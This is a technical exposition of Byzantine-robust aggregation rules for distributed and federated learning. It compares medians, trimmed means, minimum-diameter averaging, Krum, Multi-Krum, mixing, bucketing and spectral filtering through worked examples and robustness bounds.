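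A nearly even split also makes the median sensitive to a single honest contributor. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that, for vectors of length at most C, replacing one honest vector can move the coordinate-wise median by at least 2C. The further one user can move the output, the more noise a server must add to keep that user's data private. For a trimmed mean of single numbers between −C and C, replacing one number moves the result by at most 2C/(n − 2f).

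### Outside the triangle

Working coordinate by coordinate has another weakness, which can appear even when every contributor is honest. Suppose three honest contributors send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate contains two 0s and a 1, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The trimmed mean with f = 1 keeps only the middle value in each coordinate and gives the same result. But the coordinates of every weighted average of the three vectors add up to 1, so (0, 0, 0) lies outside the triangle they form. If these are gradients, a small step against their mean, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), would lower all three contributors' losses, whereas using the median leaves the model unchanged.

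The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), by symmetry. Starting from (0, 0, 0), Weiszfeld's algorithm finds it in one step, because all three vectors are at distance 1 and so get equal weights. Any later estimates stay in the triangle formed by the vectors, because they are also weighted averages of them. The geometric median rotates with the data, whereas the coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes.

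This kind of failure can occur even when κ is small. The median is in the wrong place here, but its error of 0.58 is less than the standard deviation of the honest values, 0.82, so it counts as close to the mean by that measure.

Published bounds differ on whether the coordinate-wise median also gets worse as the dimension grows. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* bounds the unsquared error and has an extra factor of √d for this rule but not for the geometric median. That factor is unnecessary, because taking square roots in the bound of Allouah and colleagues limits the error to 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)) honest standard deviations in any dimension.

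### Between the mean and the median

The Huber loss (1964) grows quadratically with distance up to a threshold τ and linearly beyond it. Vectors within τ of the estimate therefore pull on it in proportion to their distance, as in the mean, while vectors farther away all pull with the same strength, as in the geometric median.

Choosing τ is difficult. A very large τ gives the plain mean. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* shows that centred clipping, an iterative version of this idea, has no finite κ for any fixed threshold. Suppose eight honest contributors send 0 and two liars send τ/2. Both lies are below the threshold, so the output is τ/10. But the honest variance is zero, so a finite κ would require the output to be 0.

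Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, solve this by resetting τ at every step. Starting from an estimate y, the server measures the distance from y to each received vector and sets τ to the 2f-th largest of these distances. It then shortens every difference xᵢ − y that is longer than τ to length τ, adds up all n differences, divides by n − f, and moves y by the result. If this is repeated enough times, κ comes as close as desired to

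2f/(n − 3f),

provided that fewer than a third of the contributors lie. On the seven numbers, the estimate settles at 4 under both lies, just like the other rules.

With ten contributors, the coefficient in the Huber guarantee is 0.29 if one is Byzantine, 1 if two are and 6 if three are, lower than the trimmed mean's in each case. Gaucher and colleagues describe it as the tightest they know of, but the trimmed mean has the smaller proven coefficient once more than about 31 per cent of contributors are Byzantine. The Huber guarantee does not apply when one-third or more are Byzantine.

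Their comparison also makes the trimmed mean look worse than it is. They need κ below 1 for useful convergence guarantees, and they find that the Huber rule achieves this with more than five contributors per liar, while the trimmed mean needs about 25. But their tables give the trimmed mean's coefficient incorrectly, with 6f instead of f in the second factor. With the formula that Allouah and colleagues proved, nine contributors per liar are enough. The medians' proven coefficient is at least 4, so it never meets the condition. All of these figures come from upper bounds on κ, not exact values.

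## Minimum-diameter averaging, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing

Medians and trimmed means limit how far any one value can pull the result. Another family of rules uses the distances between whole vectors to choose which ones to average. The idea is that honest vectors lie fairly close together, so a vector far from most others is suspect.

### The most compact group

Minimum-diameter averaging, or MDA, is the most direct version:

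1. List every group of n − f vectors among the n received.
2. Find the diameter of each group, meaning the largest distance between two of its members.
3. Output the average of the group with the smallest diameter.

Farhadkhani and colleagues trace the rule to Rousseeuw's 1985 work and its use in distributed learning to a 2018 paper by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault.

At least one candidate group contains only honest vectors, so the chosen group is no more spread out than the honest vectors. It may still contain Byzantine vectors if they are close enough to the rest.

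On the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100, 100, the most compact group of five is 1 to 5, so MDA returns the honest mean, 3, where the median and the trimmed mean gave 4. If both liars send 6 instead, MDA picks the group 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, because its diameter is 3 and the honest group's is 4. MDA then returns 4.8, an error of 1.8, compared with 0.86 for the plain mean and 1 for the median.

The liars can cause slightly more error by sending values above 6. MDA keeps a pair of identical lies as long as they are below 7, and as they approach 7 the output approaches 5.2. The error then approaches 2.2, the most that two liars can cause on this list. If they go above 7, MDA drops them both and returns 3. Deleting suspect values therefore makes crude lies harmless but allows a larger error under careful ones. Compactness is also a weak test of honesty when liars collude, because they can send identical vectors,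 while honest contributors with different data rarely do.

### The error in diameters

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that MDA's distance from the honest mean is at most 2f/(n − f) times the honest diameter. Let S be the honest group and T the group that MDA chooses.

1. S and T each contain n − f of the n vectors. Each therefore has at most f vectors that the other lacks, and they share at least n − 2f.
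2. The shared vectors cancel when we subtract one average from the other. This leaves at most f pairs of vectors, one from each group, and a division by n − f. The error is at most f/(n − f) times the largest distance between a vector in T and a vector in S.
3. Take any such pair and any vector that the two groups share. The distance from the first vector to the shared one is at most the diameter of T, and the distance from there to the second is at most the diameter of S. The diameter of T is no larger than that of S, so the pair is at most two honest diameters apart.

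The result is twice the lower bound of f/(n − f) that applies to every rule under this criterion. The factor of 2 is exact, as one can check on a list that Bareilles and colleagues built for a different rule. Suppose that eight of ten contributors are honest, with two sending −1 and six sending 0, and that the two liars send 0.999. The honest values have a diameter of 1, but the 0s and 0.999s have a diameter of 0.999, so MDA averages those and returns about 0.25. The honest mean is −0.25, so the error is about 0.5, which is 2f/(n − f) with n = 10 and f = 2.

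(MDA also has an approximation ratio of at most 2, since its output is itself one of the candidate averages, and two points in a ball are at most two radii apart.)

### The error in standard deviations

The robustness coefficient κ compares the squared error with the honest variance, so using it here requires a link between diameter and variance. Let a and b be the two honest vectors that are farthest apart, at distance Δ. Wherever the honest mean lies, the squared distances from it to a and to b add up to at least Δ²/2. The squared distances of all n − f honest vectors add up to n − f times the variance V, so

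Δ² ≤ 2(n − f)V.

Squaring the diameter bound and substituting gives

κ ≤ 4f²/(n − f)² · 2(n − f) = 8f²/(n − f).

For ten contributors, two of them Byzantine, this bound is 4, compared with 2.67 for the trimmed mean and 7.11 for the medians. If the Byzantine fraction stays at 20 per cent, the bound grows in proportion to the number of contributors, reaching 40 for a hundred and 400 for a thousand, while the bounds for the medians and the trimmed mean do not change.

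That growth is real and does not come from a loose proof. Consider this list of single numbers:

- n − 2f honest contributors send 0;
- f − 1 honest contributors send a number barely above 0;
- one honest contributor sends D;
- all f liars send a number just inside −D, closer to 0 than −D by more than the tiny amount above.

The honest group has diameter D. The 0s and the liars together also make a group of n − f, and its diameter is slightly smaller, so MDA averages those. Its output is close to −fD/(n − f), while the honest mean is close to D/(n − f). The honest variance is close to D²(n − f − 1)/(n − f)², because only one honest value is far from the others. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives a ratio that approaches

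(f + 1)²/(n − f − 1).

If 20 per cent of contributors lie, this is 1.3 for ten contributors, 5.6 for a hundred and 51 for a thousand. With a thousand contributors, MDA's estimate is about seven standard deviations of the honest values from the honest mean.

The attack requires one honest contributor to be far from all the rest, so that 200 liars can be placed at the same distance without increasing the diameter. MDA's worst case is therefore mainly a concern with heterogeneous data, which can easily produce such an outlier. Independent noise spread over many coordinates usually doesn't, because it leaves all honest vectors at about the same distance from each other, roughly √2 standard deviations. The diameter bound then limits the error to about 0.7 standard deviations at 20 per cent liars, however many contributors there are.

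### Too many groups to search

The other difficulty is computation. With ten contributors and two liars, there are 45 groups of eight. With a hundred contributors and 20 liars, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups, and a computer checking a billion per second would need some 17,000 years for one round of training. According to Allouah and colleagues, the method takes on the order of dn² operations to compute the pairwise distances, plus up to n² for each group. The size of the model, d, affects only the first term, so the method can handle a large model but becomes impractical with many liars.

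The search is practical for small systems. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) chose MDA for LiuBei, a training system that tolerates both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers, and judged its overhead reasonable. They illustrate the system with seven workers, three of them Byzantine, so MDA has only 35 groups to compare. LiuBei as a whole, including its replicated servers, had a convergence overhead of about 24 per cent compared with ordinary TensorFlow.

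Yi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, replaced the search with two problems from clustering. One is to find the smallest ball that contains n − f of the vectors, and the other is to find the point with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm always solves them in a reasonable time, but efficient algorithms can find solutions within a factor of 2 of the best. Yi and colleagues proved that such an approximate smallest ball gives an error of the best possible order relative to the honest diameter, and that such an approximate solution to the second problem gives a κ of the best possible order.

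Approximating the minimum-diameter search weakens the error bound only slightly. Suppose the server considers only balls centred on a received vector, takes the smallest one that contains n − f vectors, and averages the vectors in it. This requires only the pairwise distances. A ball of radius Δ, the honest diameter, centred on any honest vector contains all the honest vectors. The chosen radius is therefore at most Δ, and two vectors in the chosen ball are at most 2Δ apart. By the stepping-stone argument, a chosen vector and an honest one are then at most 3Δ apart. The error is at most 3f/(n − f) honest diameters, compared with 2f/(n − f) for the full search.

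The second clustering problem also removes the growth of κ with n. Its exact solution is the group of n − f vectors with the smallest variance. The analysis uses a bound on how far a group's average can move when vectors are removed. Suppose we remove f vectors from a group of n − f, and the average moves by a distance a. The average of the removed vectors must then lie on the opposite side of the original average, at a distance of a(n − 2f)/f, so the group's variance is at least a²(n − 2f)/f. Removing f vectors therefore moves the average by at most √(f/(n − 2f)) times the group's standard deviation, and the bound is smaller if we remove fewer.

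Now compare the smallest-variance group with the honest group. They share at least n − 2f vectors, and the average of the shared part is within that distance of both groups' averages. Since the chosen group's standard deviation is no larger than the honest one, the two averages are at most 2√(f/(n − 2f)) honest standard deviations apart, so

κ ≤ 4f/(n − 2f).

The bound 4f/(n − 2f) is four times the universal floor and depends only on the fraction of liars. On the list of −1s, 0s and 0.999s, the ratio can be made arbitrarily close to this bound, so the bound is exactly the rule's optimal coefficient κ*. With ten contributors, two of them liars, it is 1.33. On the list that defeats MDA, the smallest-variance group contains all the values at or near 0 and a single liar, and with a thousand contributors the ratio is 0.005 instead of 51.

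In the seven-number example, neither MDA nor the smallest-variance rule protects against a carefully chosen false value. The group 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 has a smaller variance than the honest group, so the smallest-variance rule returns that group's mean, 4.8, as MDA does.

### Krum

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, avoids the search by giving each vector a score. The score of xᵢ is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f received vectors nearest to it, counting xᵢ itself at distance zero. The server outputs the vector with the lowest score. (Blanchard and colleagues left out one more vector from each sum. Farhadkhani and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues changed this so that the rule works for any f below n/2, and their version is the one described here.)

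If both liars send 100 in the seven-number example, the number 3 has the lowest score, 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and Krum returns the honest mean exactly. If both send 6, the scores are as follows:

| Value | Five nearest values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 and two of 2, 6, 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 14 |

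Krum returns 5, an honest contributor's value that is 2 away from the honest mean. The liars' two 6s made this extreme value look central, so they skewed the result without having their own value selected.

Krum computes all the pairwise distances, so it takes on the order of dn² operations. This is more than the medians require, but it does not grow exponentially with the number of Byzantine workers.

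Krum's optimal coefficient is between 1 and 7.8 for two liars in ten. It stays large even when liars are very rare, because Krum outputs a single contributor's vector and so keeps all of that contributor's noise. Suppose the honest vectors are n − f perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the liars are far away. Every honest vector is then exactly one standard deviation from the honest mean, so the ratio is 1 whichever of them Krum selects, whether the liars make up a tenth of the contributors or a millionth. The plain mean of a thousand honest vectors would have no error on the same task.

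The scores themselves contain more information than Krum uses. Finding the vector with the lowest score amounts to solving the second clustering problem with the centre restricted to the received vectors, and this restriction at most doubles the total squared distance. The n − f nearest neighbours of Krum's winner therefore form a group whose variance is at most 2V. If the server outputs the average of that group instead of the winner itself, the argument for the smallest-variance group carries over with a factor of 1 + √2 in place of 2, and

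κ ≤ (1 + √2)² · f/(n − 2f).

This bound differs from the one Bareilles and colleagues proved for Krum only in having f instead of n − f in the numerator, and the extra computation is negligible. With two Byzantine workers out of ten, the bound falls from 7.8 to 1.9.

### Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues also proposed Multi-Krum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. Krum is the case m = 1, and the theory covers values of m up to n − f. On the seven numbers with m = 5, Multi-Krum returns 3 under the crude lie and 4.8 under the subtle one, the same as MDA. According to Bareilles and colleagues, practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, although it was not analysed in the original paper.

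Bareilles and colleagues describe their own analysis as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. In fact, Farhadkhani and colleagues had already bounded its error in 2022, in an appendix, as a multiple of the honest diameter. For m = n − f, the multiple is

f/(n − f) · (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))),

which is slightly more than MDA's when liars are rare. Converting diameters to variances as before gives a κ that grows with n at a fixed fraction of liars, so the 2026 bound was still an advance. For m = n − f it is

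κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

The printed theorem has its inequality sign reversed, but the proof establishes an upper bound. The list of −1s, 0s and numbers just below 1 gives the matching lower bound of 4f/(n − 2f) when fewer than a third of the contributors are Byzantine.

For ten contributors, two of them Byzantine, Multi-Krum's coefficient is between 1.3 and 4.4, and Krum's is between 1 and 7.8. Multi-Krum has the lower upper bound, but the ranges overlap, so these figures do not prove that it is more robust. For smaller m, Multi-Krum's guarantee is better than Krum's only if m is large enough, which means above about 17 per cent of n when Byzantine contributors are rare.

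As the fraction of Byzantine workers goes to zero, the upper bound tends to 1, although Multi-Krum with m = n − f becomes the plain mean when f is zero and then has no error. The proof splits the error into a part due to the Byzantine vectors that Multi-Krum keeps and a part due to the honest vectors that it keeps. It bounds the honest part as though all the kept honest vectors could deviate from the honest mean in the same direction, which they can't, because the deviations of all honest vectors add up to zero. The sum of the kept honest vectors' deviations therefore has the same length as the sum of the deviations of the honest vectors left out, of which there are at most f.

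With this correction, the honest part contributes at most √(f/(n − f)) standard deviations instead of 1. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged, and the bound becomes

κ* ≤ (√(f/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − 2f)) + f/√((n − f)(n − 2f)))².

Every term in the bound now goes to zero as f/n does. With one Byzantine contributor in a thousand, the bound falls from 1.09 to 0.006, the same as the trimmed mean's. The new bound also shows that Multi-Krum has a smaller coefficient than Krum when Byzantine contributors are fairly rare. With ten Byzantine contributors in a hundred, Multi-Krum's coefficient is at most 0.90, while Krum's is at least 1.20.

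The ranges below are for ten contributors and use the lower and upper bounds above. They show the published and corrected upper bounds for Multi-Krum separately.

| Liars among ten | MDA | Smallest variance (exact) | Krum | Multi-Krum, published | Multi-Krum, corrected upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.89 | 0.5 | 1 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.33 to 4 | 1.33 | 1 to 7.8 | 1.33 to 4.4 | 2.6 |
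| 3 | 3 to 10.3 | 3 | 1.33 to 10.2 | 3 to 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 8 to 21.3 | 8 | 2 to 17.5 | 2 to 17.3 | 15.8 |

With four Byzantine workers, the lower bounds on the coefficients of MDA and the smallest-variance rule are both 8, four times the lower bound of 2 that holds for every rule. Krum's true coefficient could be smaller than theirs in this case, but nobody has proved that it is.

### Mixing before aggregating

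Instead of designing a new rule, one can process the vectors before giving them to an old one. Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which works as follows:

1. For each received vector xᵢ, find the n − f received vectors nearest to it, counting xᵢ itself.
2. Replace xᵢ with their average, yᵢ.
3. Apply an ordinary robust rule, such as the median or Krum, to y₁, …, yₙ.

The server does all of this itself, so a liar can interfere only through the vector it sent. The total number of vectors and the number that belong to liars both stay the same.

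When both liars send 100, the five values nearest to each honest number are 1 to 5, so all five honest numbers become 3. The liars' numbers each become 42.4, the average of 3, 4, 5, 100 and 100. The median of the mixed list is exactly 3, and so is the output of any rule with a finite κ, because five of the seven mixed values are 3.

Mixing is less useful when both liars send 6. The values 1, 2 and 3 each become 3, while 5 and the two 6s each become 4.8. The value 4 becomes either 4 or 4.8, depending on how a tie among its neighbours is broken. This new value is the median of the mixed list, so the result is no better than the ordinary median of 4 and may be worse.

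The general guarantee is that if a rule has coefficient κ, the same rule after mixing has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

The factor f/(n − f) is what medians and Krum lack, and the proof shows where it comes from.

For an honest contributor i, the n − f nearest neighbours of xᵢ and the honest group each include at most f vectors that the other lacks, as in the proof for MDA. The neighbours' total squared distance from xᵢ is also no greater than that of the honest vectors. Allouah and colleagues deduce that the squared distance from yᵢ to the honest mean is at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from xᵢ to the honest vectors.

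Averaging this over all honest contributors introduces the average squared distance between two honest vectors, which equals 2V. The average squared distance from the mixed honest vectors to the honest mean is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) · V. When Byzantine contributors are rare, mixing brings all the honest vectors close to the honest mean.

The average squared distance just bounded equals V′ + B, where V′ is the variance of the mixed honest vectors and B is the squared distance between their mean and the original honest mean. B is the bias that liars introduce by getting into honest contributors' neighbourhoods. The robust rule's output has a squared error of at most κV′ around the mixed mean, so its squared distance from the original honest mean is at most (κ + 1)(V′ + B). The bound on V′ + B then gives the guarantee.

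Some rules, such as either median, have a κ that stays constant as liars become rare. Nearest-neighbour mixing reduces this κ to order f/n, the same order as the lower bound. With one liar in a thousand, the medians' κ falls from just above 4 to 0.04.

The constant 8 matters when liars are common. With ten contributors and two liars, the new bound is 2(κ + 1), which is larger than κ, so the theorem gives no improvement for any rule. Krum's bound, for example, rises from 7.8 to 17.5. For Krum and the medians, the guarantee improves only if liars make up less than about 10 per cent of contributors. The trimmed mean's κ already has the right order, and mixing worsens its bound even with one liar in a thousand, from 0.006 to 0.008.

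These comparisons are between upper bounds, so mixing may well help even where the theorem does not show it. Allouah and colleagues found that mixing clearly improved the trimmed mean in experiments. Their worst-case analysis cannot explain this improvement, but they suspect that an average-case analysis would.

Mixing takes on the order of dn² operations, about as many as Krum. For models with billions of parameters, this adds substantially to the computation for a median, which takes about dn operations. However, Allouah and colleagues stress that the number of operations grows only linearly in d, and that approximate methods for finding neighbours could reduce it.

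### Bucketing and Bulyan

Bucketing, the earlier pre-processing step of Karimireddy and colleagues, takes less computation than nearest-neighbour mixing. The server randomly shuffles the n vectors, divides them into buckets of s, and applies a robust rule to the bucket averages. Averaging s honest vectors reduces their variance by a factor of about s, on average over the shuffles.

Bucketing increases the fraction of bad inputs, because a single Byzantine contributor controls the average of its whole bucket. With ten contributors, two of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, the Byzantine contributors land in different buckets with probability 8/9. The rule then receives two bad inputs out of five instead of two out of ten. To keep the bad buckets in the minority in every shuffle, the bucket size s can be at most about n/(2f), where n is the number of contributors and f the number that are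 Byzantine, so buckets must be small when Byzantine contributors are common.

The reduction in variance is not certain either. If four honest contributors send 0, 0, 10 and 10, a third of all shuffles put equal values in the same bucket, so the bucket averages are 0 and 10 and the variance is unchanged. Allouah and colleagues, who were arguing for their own method, point out that Byzantine contributors can do the most damage in such rounds. Nearest-neighbour mixing has no random step, so its guarantee holds in every round.

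They also measured the difference during training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 17 contributors, two of them Byzantine. At each step they divided the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean by the honest standard deviation. Under both of the attacks they plotted, this error was consistently lower and fluctuated less with mixing than with bucketing. Unlike κ, this measurement covers only the lists that arose in those runs, but it shows that the unlucky shuffles have a visible effect.

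Bulyan addresses a weakness of distance-based rules in high dimensions. Suppose honest vectors have a million coordinates, and each coordinate typically deviates from the honest mean by 0.01. Every honest vector is then about 10 away from the honest mean. A Byzantine worker can send the honest mean with nearly 10 added to one coordinate. By distance alone, this vector looks as good as an honest one, although that coordinate is off by about a thousand times the usual deviation. A bound on κ does not rule this out, because it limits the total error but not how the error is distributed over the coordinates.

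El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced Bulyan in 2018 to address this problem. It first selects n − 2f vectors by repeatedly applying a rule such as Krum. In each coordinate, it then averages only the selected values closest to their median, which removes the single extreme coordinate. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 contributors, so with ten it can tolerate one liar, whereas MDA, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing all have guarantees for up to four.

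## Estimating the population mean from random samples

The coefficient κ covers every list of honest vectors, including lists that real data would almost never produce. Stronger guarantees are possible if the honest vectors vary at random in a known way. Suppose every honest contributor sends the average of m independent samples from the same distribution, and the server estimates the population mean. In training, each sample is the gradient of the loss on one data point.

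### Noise and bias

In a simple example, n = 1,000 contributors each have m = 10,000 samples of a single coordinate with standard deviation 1, and 100 of them lie. Averaging m samples divides the standard deviation by √m, so an honest contributor's average is typically about 0.01 from the population mean. If everyone were honest, the average of all ten million samples would typically be within about 0.0003 of the population mean. The sampling noise in this overall average depends only on the total number of samples, nm.

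Liars add a bias, which depends on the data differently. Suppose the honest averages follow a normal curve. The population mean could be 0, with the liars sending somewhat high values, or 0.0028, with the liars sending somewhat low ones. The normal curves for these two cases overlap so much that liars making up a tenth of the contributors can hide the difference between them. The messages then have the same distribution in both cases, so no rule can tell the cases apart, and any estimate is off by at least 0.0014 in one of them.

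Recruiting more contributors does not lower this floor if a tenth of the new ones lie too. More data per contributor does, because it narrows the curves:

| Contributors | Samples each | Sampling noise | Unavoidable bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00014 |

Yin and colleagues proved the general version. For normal data in d dimensions, every algorithm has a constant probability of an error of at least the order of

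f/(n√m) + √(d/(nm)).

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise. Their proof assumes that each contributor is independently a liar with probability f/n, but they expect the result to hold for a fixed number of liars too. Both terms vanish as m grows, whereas some error remains with heterogeneous data, as *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* points out.

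### Rates for the median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues also bounded the error of gradient descent with each of their two rules. Their main results are for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate, so that a small error in the gradient leads to a small error in the parameters. Leaving out logarithms and the dimension, the final error is of order

- median: f/(n√m) + 1/√(nm) + 1/m;
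- trimmed mean: f/(n√m) + 1/√(nm).

The trimmed mean therefore matches the lower bound in f, n and m. The median has an extra term because the median of skewed data differs from its mean. Averaging m samples makes the distribution nearly symmetric, which shrinks this gap to order 1/m. The extra term is harmless once m is at least about n. But if each contributor is a phone with only a few samples, the term dominates the error, and adding phones does not reduce it.

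Under the worst-case analysis, the median could be one standard deviation of the honest values away from their mean even with no Byzantine workers, which here would be an error of order 1/√m. Yin and colleagues obtained the smaller error by bounding how far the distribution of an average of m samples can be from normal.

The median's rate requires the gradients to have bounded variance and bounded skewness in each coordinate. The trimmed mean has a better rate but needs the stronger assumption that each coordinate is sub-exponential, which means roughly that the probability of a large value falls at least exponentially with its size.

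These rates omit constants, so they do not show which rule is better in a particular case. In the example with 1,000 contributors, suppose all 100 liars send huge values. The median of all the numbers is the point below which five-ninths of the honest averages lie, which is 0.0014 above the population mean. No rule can guarantee a smaller bias. The trimmed mean discards the liars' values and the 100 lowest honest averages, so its estimate is 0.0021 too high. Without liars, the trimmed mean is more accurate than the median, because its sampling noise is only about 3 per cent larger than the plain mean's, while the median's is about 25 per cent larger.

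The proved bound is much weaker than this calculation. Yin and colleagues give explicit constants for the median. With normal data, and with the size of the parameter space and the smoothness of the loss both set to 1, their bound is about 0.0106, which is roughly the error of a single honest contributor working alone. More than half of the bound comes from reusing data. Each contributor computes every gradient from the same samples, so liars who know the data could steer the model towards parameters where the honest gradients happen to be unrepresentative. The bound therefore has to hold for all parameters at once.

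Yin and colleagues also analysed a method that uses one round of communication, in which each contributor trains its own model to completion and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the models. For quadratic losses, this method's error has the same order as that of median-based gradient descent.

### The geometric median of group means

Chen, Su and Xu, in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, average before taking a median:

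1. Before training, the server divides the n contributors into k groups of equal size.
2. In each round, it averages the gradients within each group.
3. It takes the geometric median of the k averages and uses it for the step.

With k = 1 this is the plain mean, and with k = n it is the ordinary geometric median. As in bucketing, each of the f Byzantine workers can corrupt one group, and the corrupted groups must be a minority, so k must be more than 2f.

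The geometric median needs more than a bare majority of good groups. If all but a fraction a of the group averages lie within a distance r of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a) times r. This factor is 6 when 40 per cent of the groups are bad and 51 when 49 per cent are. Some groups without liars will also have poor averages by chance. Chen, Su and Xu therefore require k to be at least 2(1 + ε)f for some fixed ε > 0. Since there cannot be more groups than contributors, 2(1 + ε)f can be at most n.

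If the server chooses k close to this minimum, the error in the parameters settles at order √(df/(nm)), which is √f times the error when no contributor lies. For a fixed dimension, the error is of order √(f/n)/√m, compared with (f/n)/√m for the trimmed mean. If one contributor in a thousand lies, √(f/n) is about 0.03 and f/n is 0.001. Chen, Su and Xu suspected that the factor √f might not be fundamental.

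Grouping can even increase the error. If the server splits 1,000 contributors, 100 of them Byzantine, into 250 groups of four, the standard deviation of the honest inputs halves, but the share of bad inputs rises from 10 to as much as 40 per cent. In one coordinate with normal data, the Byzantine contributors can then shift the median by 0.0048, more than three times as far as without groups.

Grouping is useful when liars are rare and the distribution of individual vectors is skewed. In the earlier example of a word that 40 per cent of contributors use, each honest contributor sends 0 or 1, so the median is 0 even though the mean is 0.4. With ten groups of 100, the average of each honest group is typically within 0.05 of 0.4, and so is the median of all ten averages, even if one group contains a liar.

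The guarantee also requires each group to hold more than d samples, up to a logarithmic factor. The groups of four hold 40,000 samples each, far too few for a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters.

### Small errors in a million coordinates

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) point out in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that estimating each coordinate separately can produce an error that grows with √d. For example, if Byzantine workers bias each of a million coordinates by 0.0014, the total error has length 1.4.

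The bias in the lower bound has no such factor, because the overlap between two normal distributions with equal noise in every direction depends only on the distance between their means, not on the number of coordinates. The smallest bias that any rule can guarantee is therefore still 0.0014 for the whole vector.

The geometric median does not solve the problem either. Suppose honest vectors have independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, so that each lies about √d from the population mean, and all the liars send the same distant vector. The liars pull the estimate with strength f. If the estimate moves a distance t towards them, the honest vectors are so far away that each one's pull changes by only about t/√d. The honest vectors together pull back with strength (n − f)t/√d, which balances the liars' pull at about

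t = f√d/(n − f).

With a million coordinates and noise of 0.01 in each, 100 Byzantine contributors among 1,000 can shift the geometric median by about 1.1. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) proved in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that the geometric median's error grows with the number of coordinates.

An error of 1.4 is small by the standard of κ. The honest vectors are about 10 from their mean, and κ at its universal lower bound would still allow an error of 3.5. But that bound comes from a list of 0s and 1s, which varies in only one direction. Independent noise spreads the same total variance over a million directions, so each direction has little variance to conceal a false vector.

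The practical gain from removing the √d also depends on the number of contributors, because sampling noise adds up over coordinates too. In the example, the noise reaches 0.32, so the liars' bias is about four times the noise, as in one coordinate. The ratio of bias to noise is of order f/√n in any dimension. With four liars among 40 contributors, the median's bias is slightly smaller than the noise, so a better rule could improve the estimate only a little.

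### Finding the direction of the lie

Suppose honest vectors have 10,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth of the contributors send false vectors equal to the population mean plus 1 in every coordinate. No single coordinate of a false vector looks unusual, and each false vector is √10,000 = 100 from the population mean, about as far as an honest one. But along the direction in which all coordinates increase equally, honest vectors are typically about 1 from the mean, while false vectors are 100 from it.

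Spectral filtering searches for such directions. Let s² be the variance of the honest vectors along some direction, and let b be the distance by which the liars shift the plain mean along it. The variance of all n vectors in that direction is then

(1 − f/n)s² + (f/n) · (the liars' own variance) + b²(n − f)/f.

This identity holds because a minority of liars can move the mean by b only if their vectors are, on average, bn/f away from the honest ones. In the example, b is 10 and the last term is 900, while the honest variance is 1. If no direction has a variance above 1.1, the last term is at most 0.2, and the liars cannot have moved the mean by more than about 0.15.

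Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, describe the filter as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining vectors. The matrix gives the variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction of largest variance, which is the matrix's top eigenvector.
3. If that variance is below a threshold, output the mean and stop.
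4. Otherwise, measure how far each vector lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are more vectors than honest data would produce, delete those vectors, and return to step 1.

In normal data, for example, only about one value in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations from the mean. If a tenth of the vectors lie that far out, nearly all of them are false. When the only assumption is a bound on the variance, honest data can have outliers too, so the filter picks the cut-off at random so that it removes more false vectors than honest ones on average. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019) describes a variant that removes vectors at random according to their distance along the direction.

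Byzantine workers can try to mislead the search by placing a few vectors far out on both sides of the mean, which creates a large variance in a direction unrelated to the bias. The filter deletes these vectors and searches again.

Lai and colleagues first discard vectors too far from the coordinate-wise median, which limits the total variance that Byzantine workers can add. They then split the space into two halves, one containing the directions with smaller variances. In that half, Byzantine workers cannot have shifted the mean much, so the plain mean is accurate. They repeat the procedure in the other half until a single dimension remains, and take its median. For normal data with equal noise in every direction, their error is of order (f/n)√(log d) standard deviations of the noise, while the filter's is of order (f/n)√(log(n/f)), which does not depend on the dimension d.

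The size of the unavoidable bias depends on how often honest vectors are extreme. The table gives its order, in standard deviations along the direction with the most variance:

| Assumption about honest vectors | Order of the unavoidable bias | One liar in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | f/n | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Bounded fourth moments | (f/n)^(3/4) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
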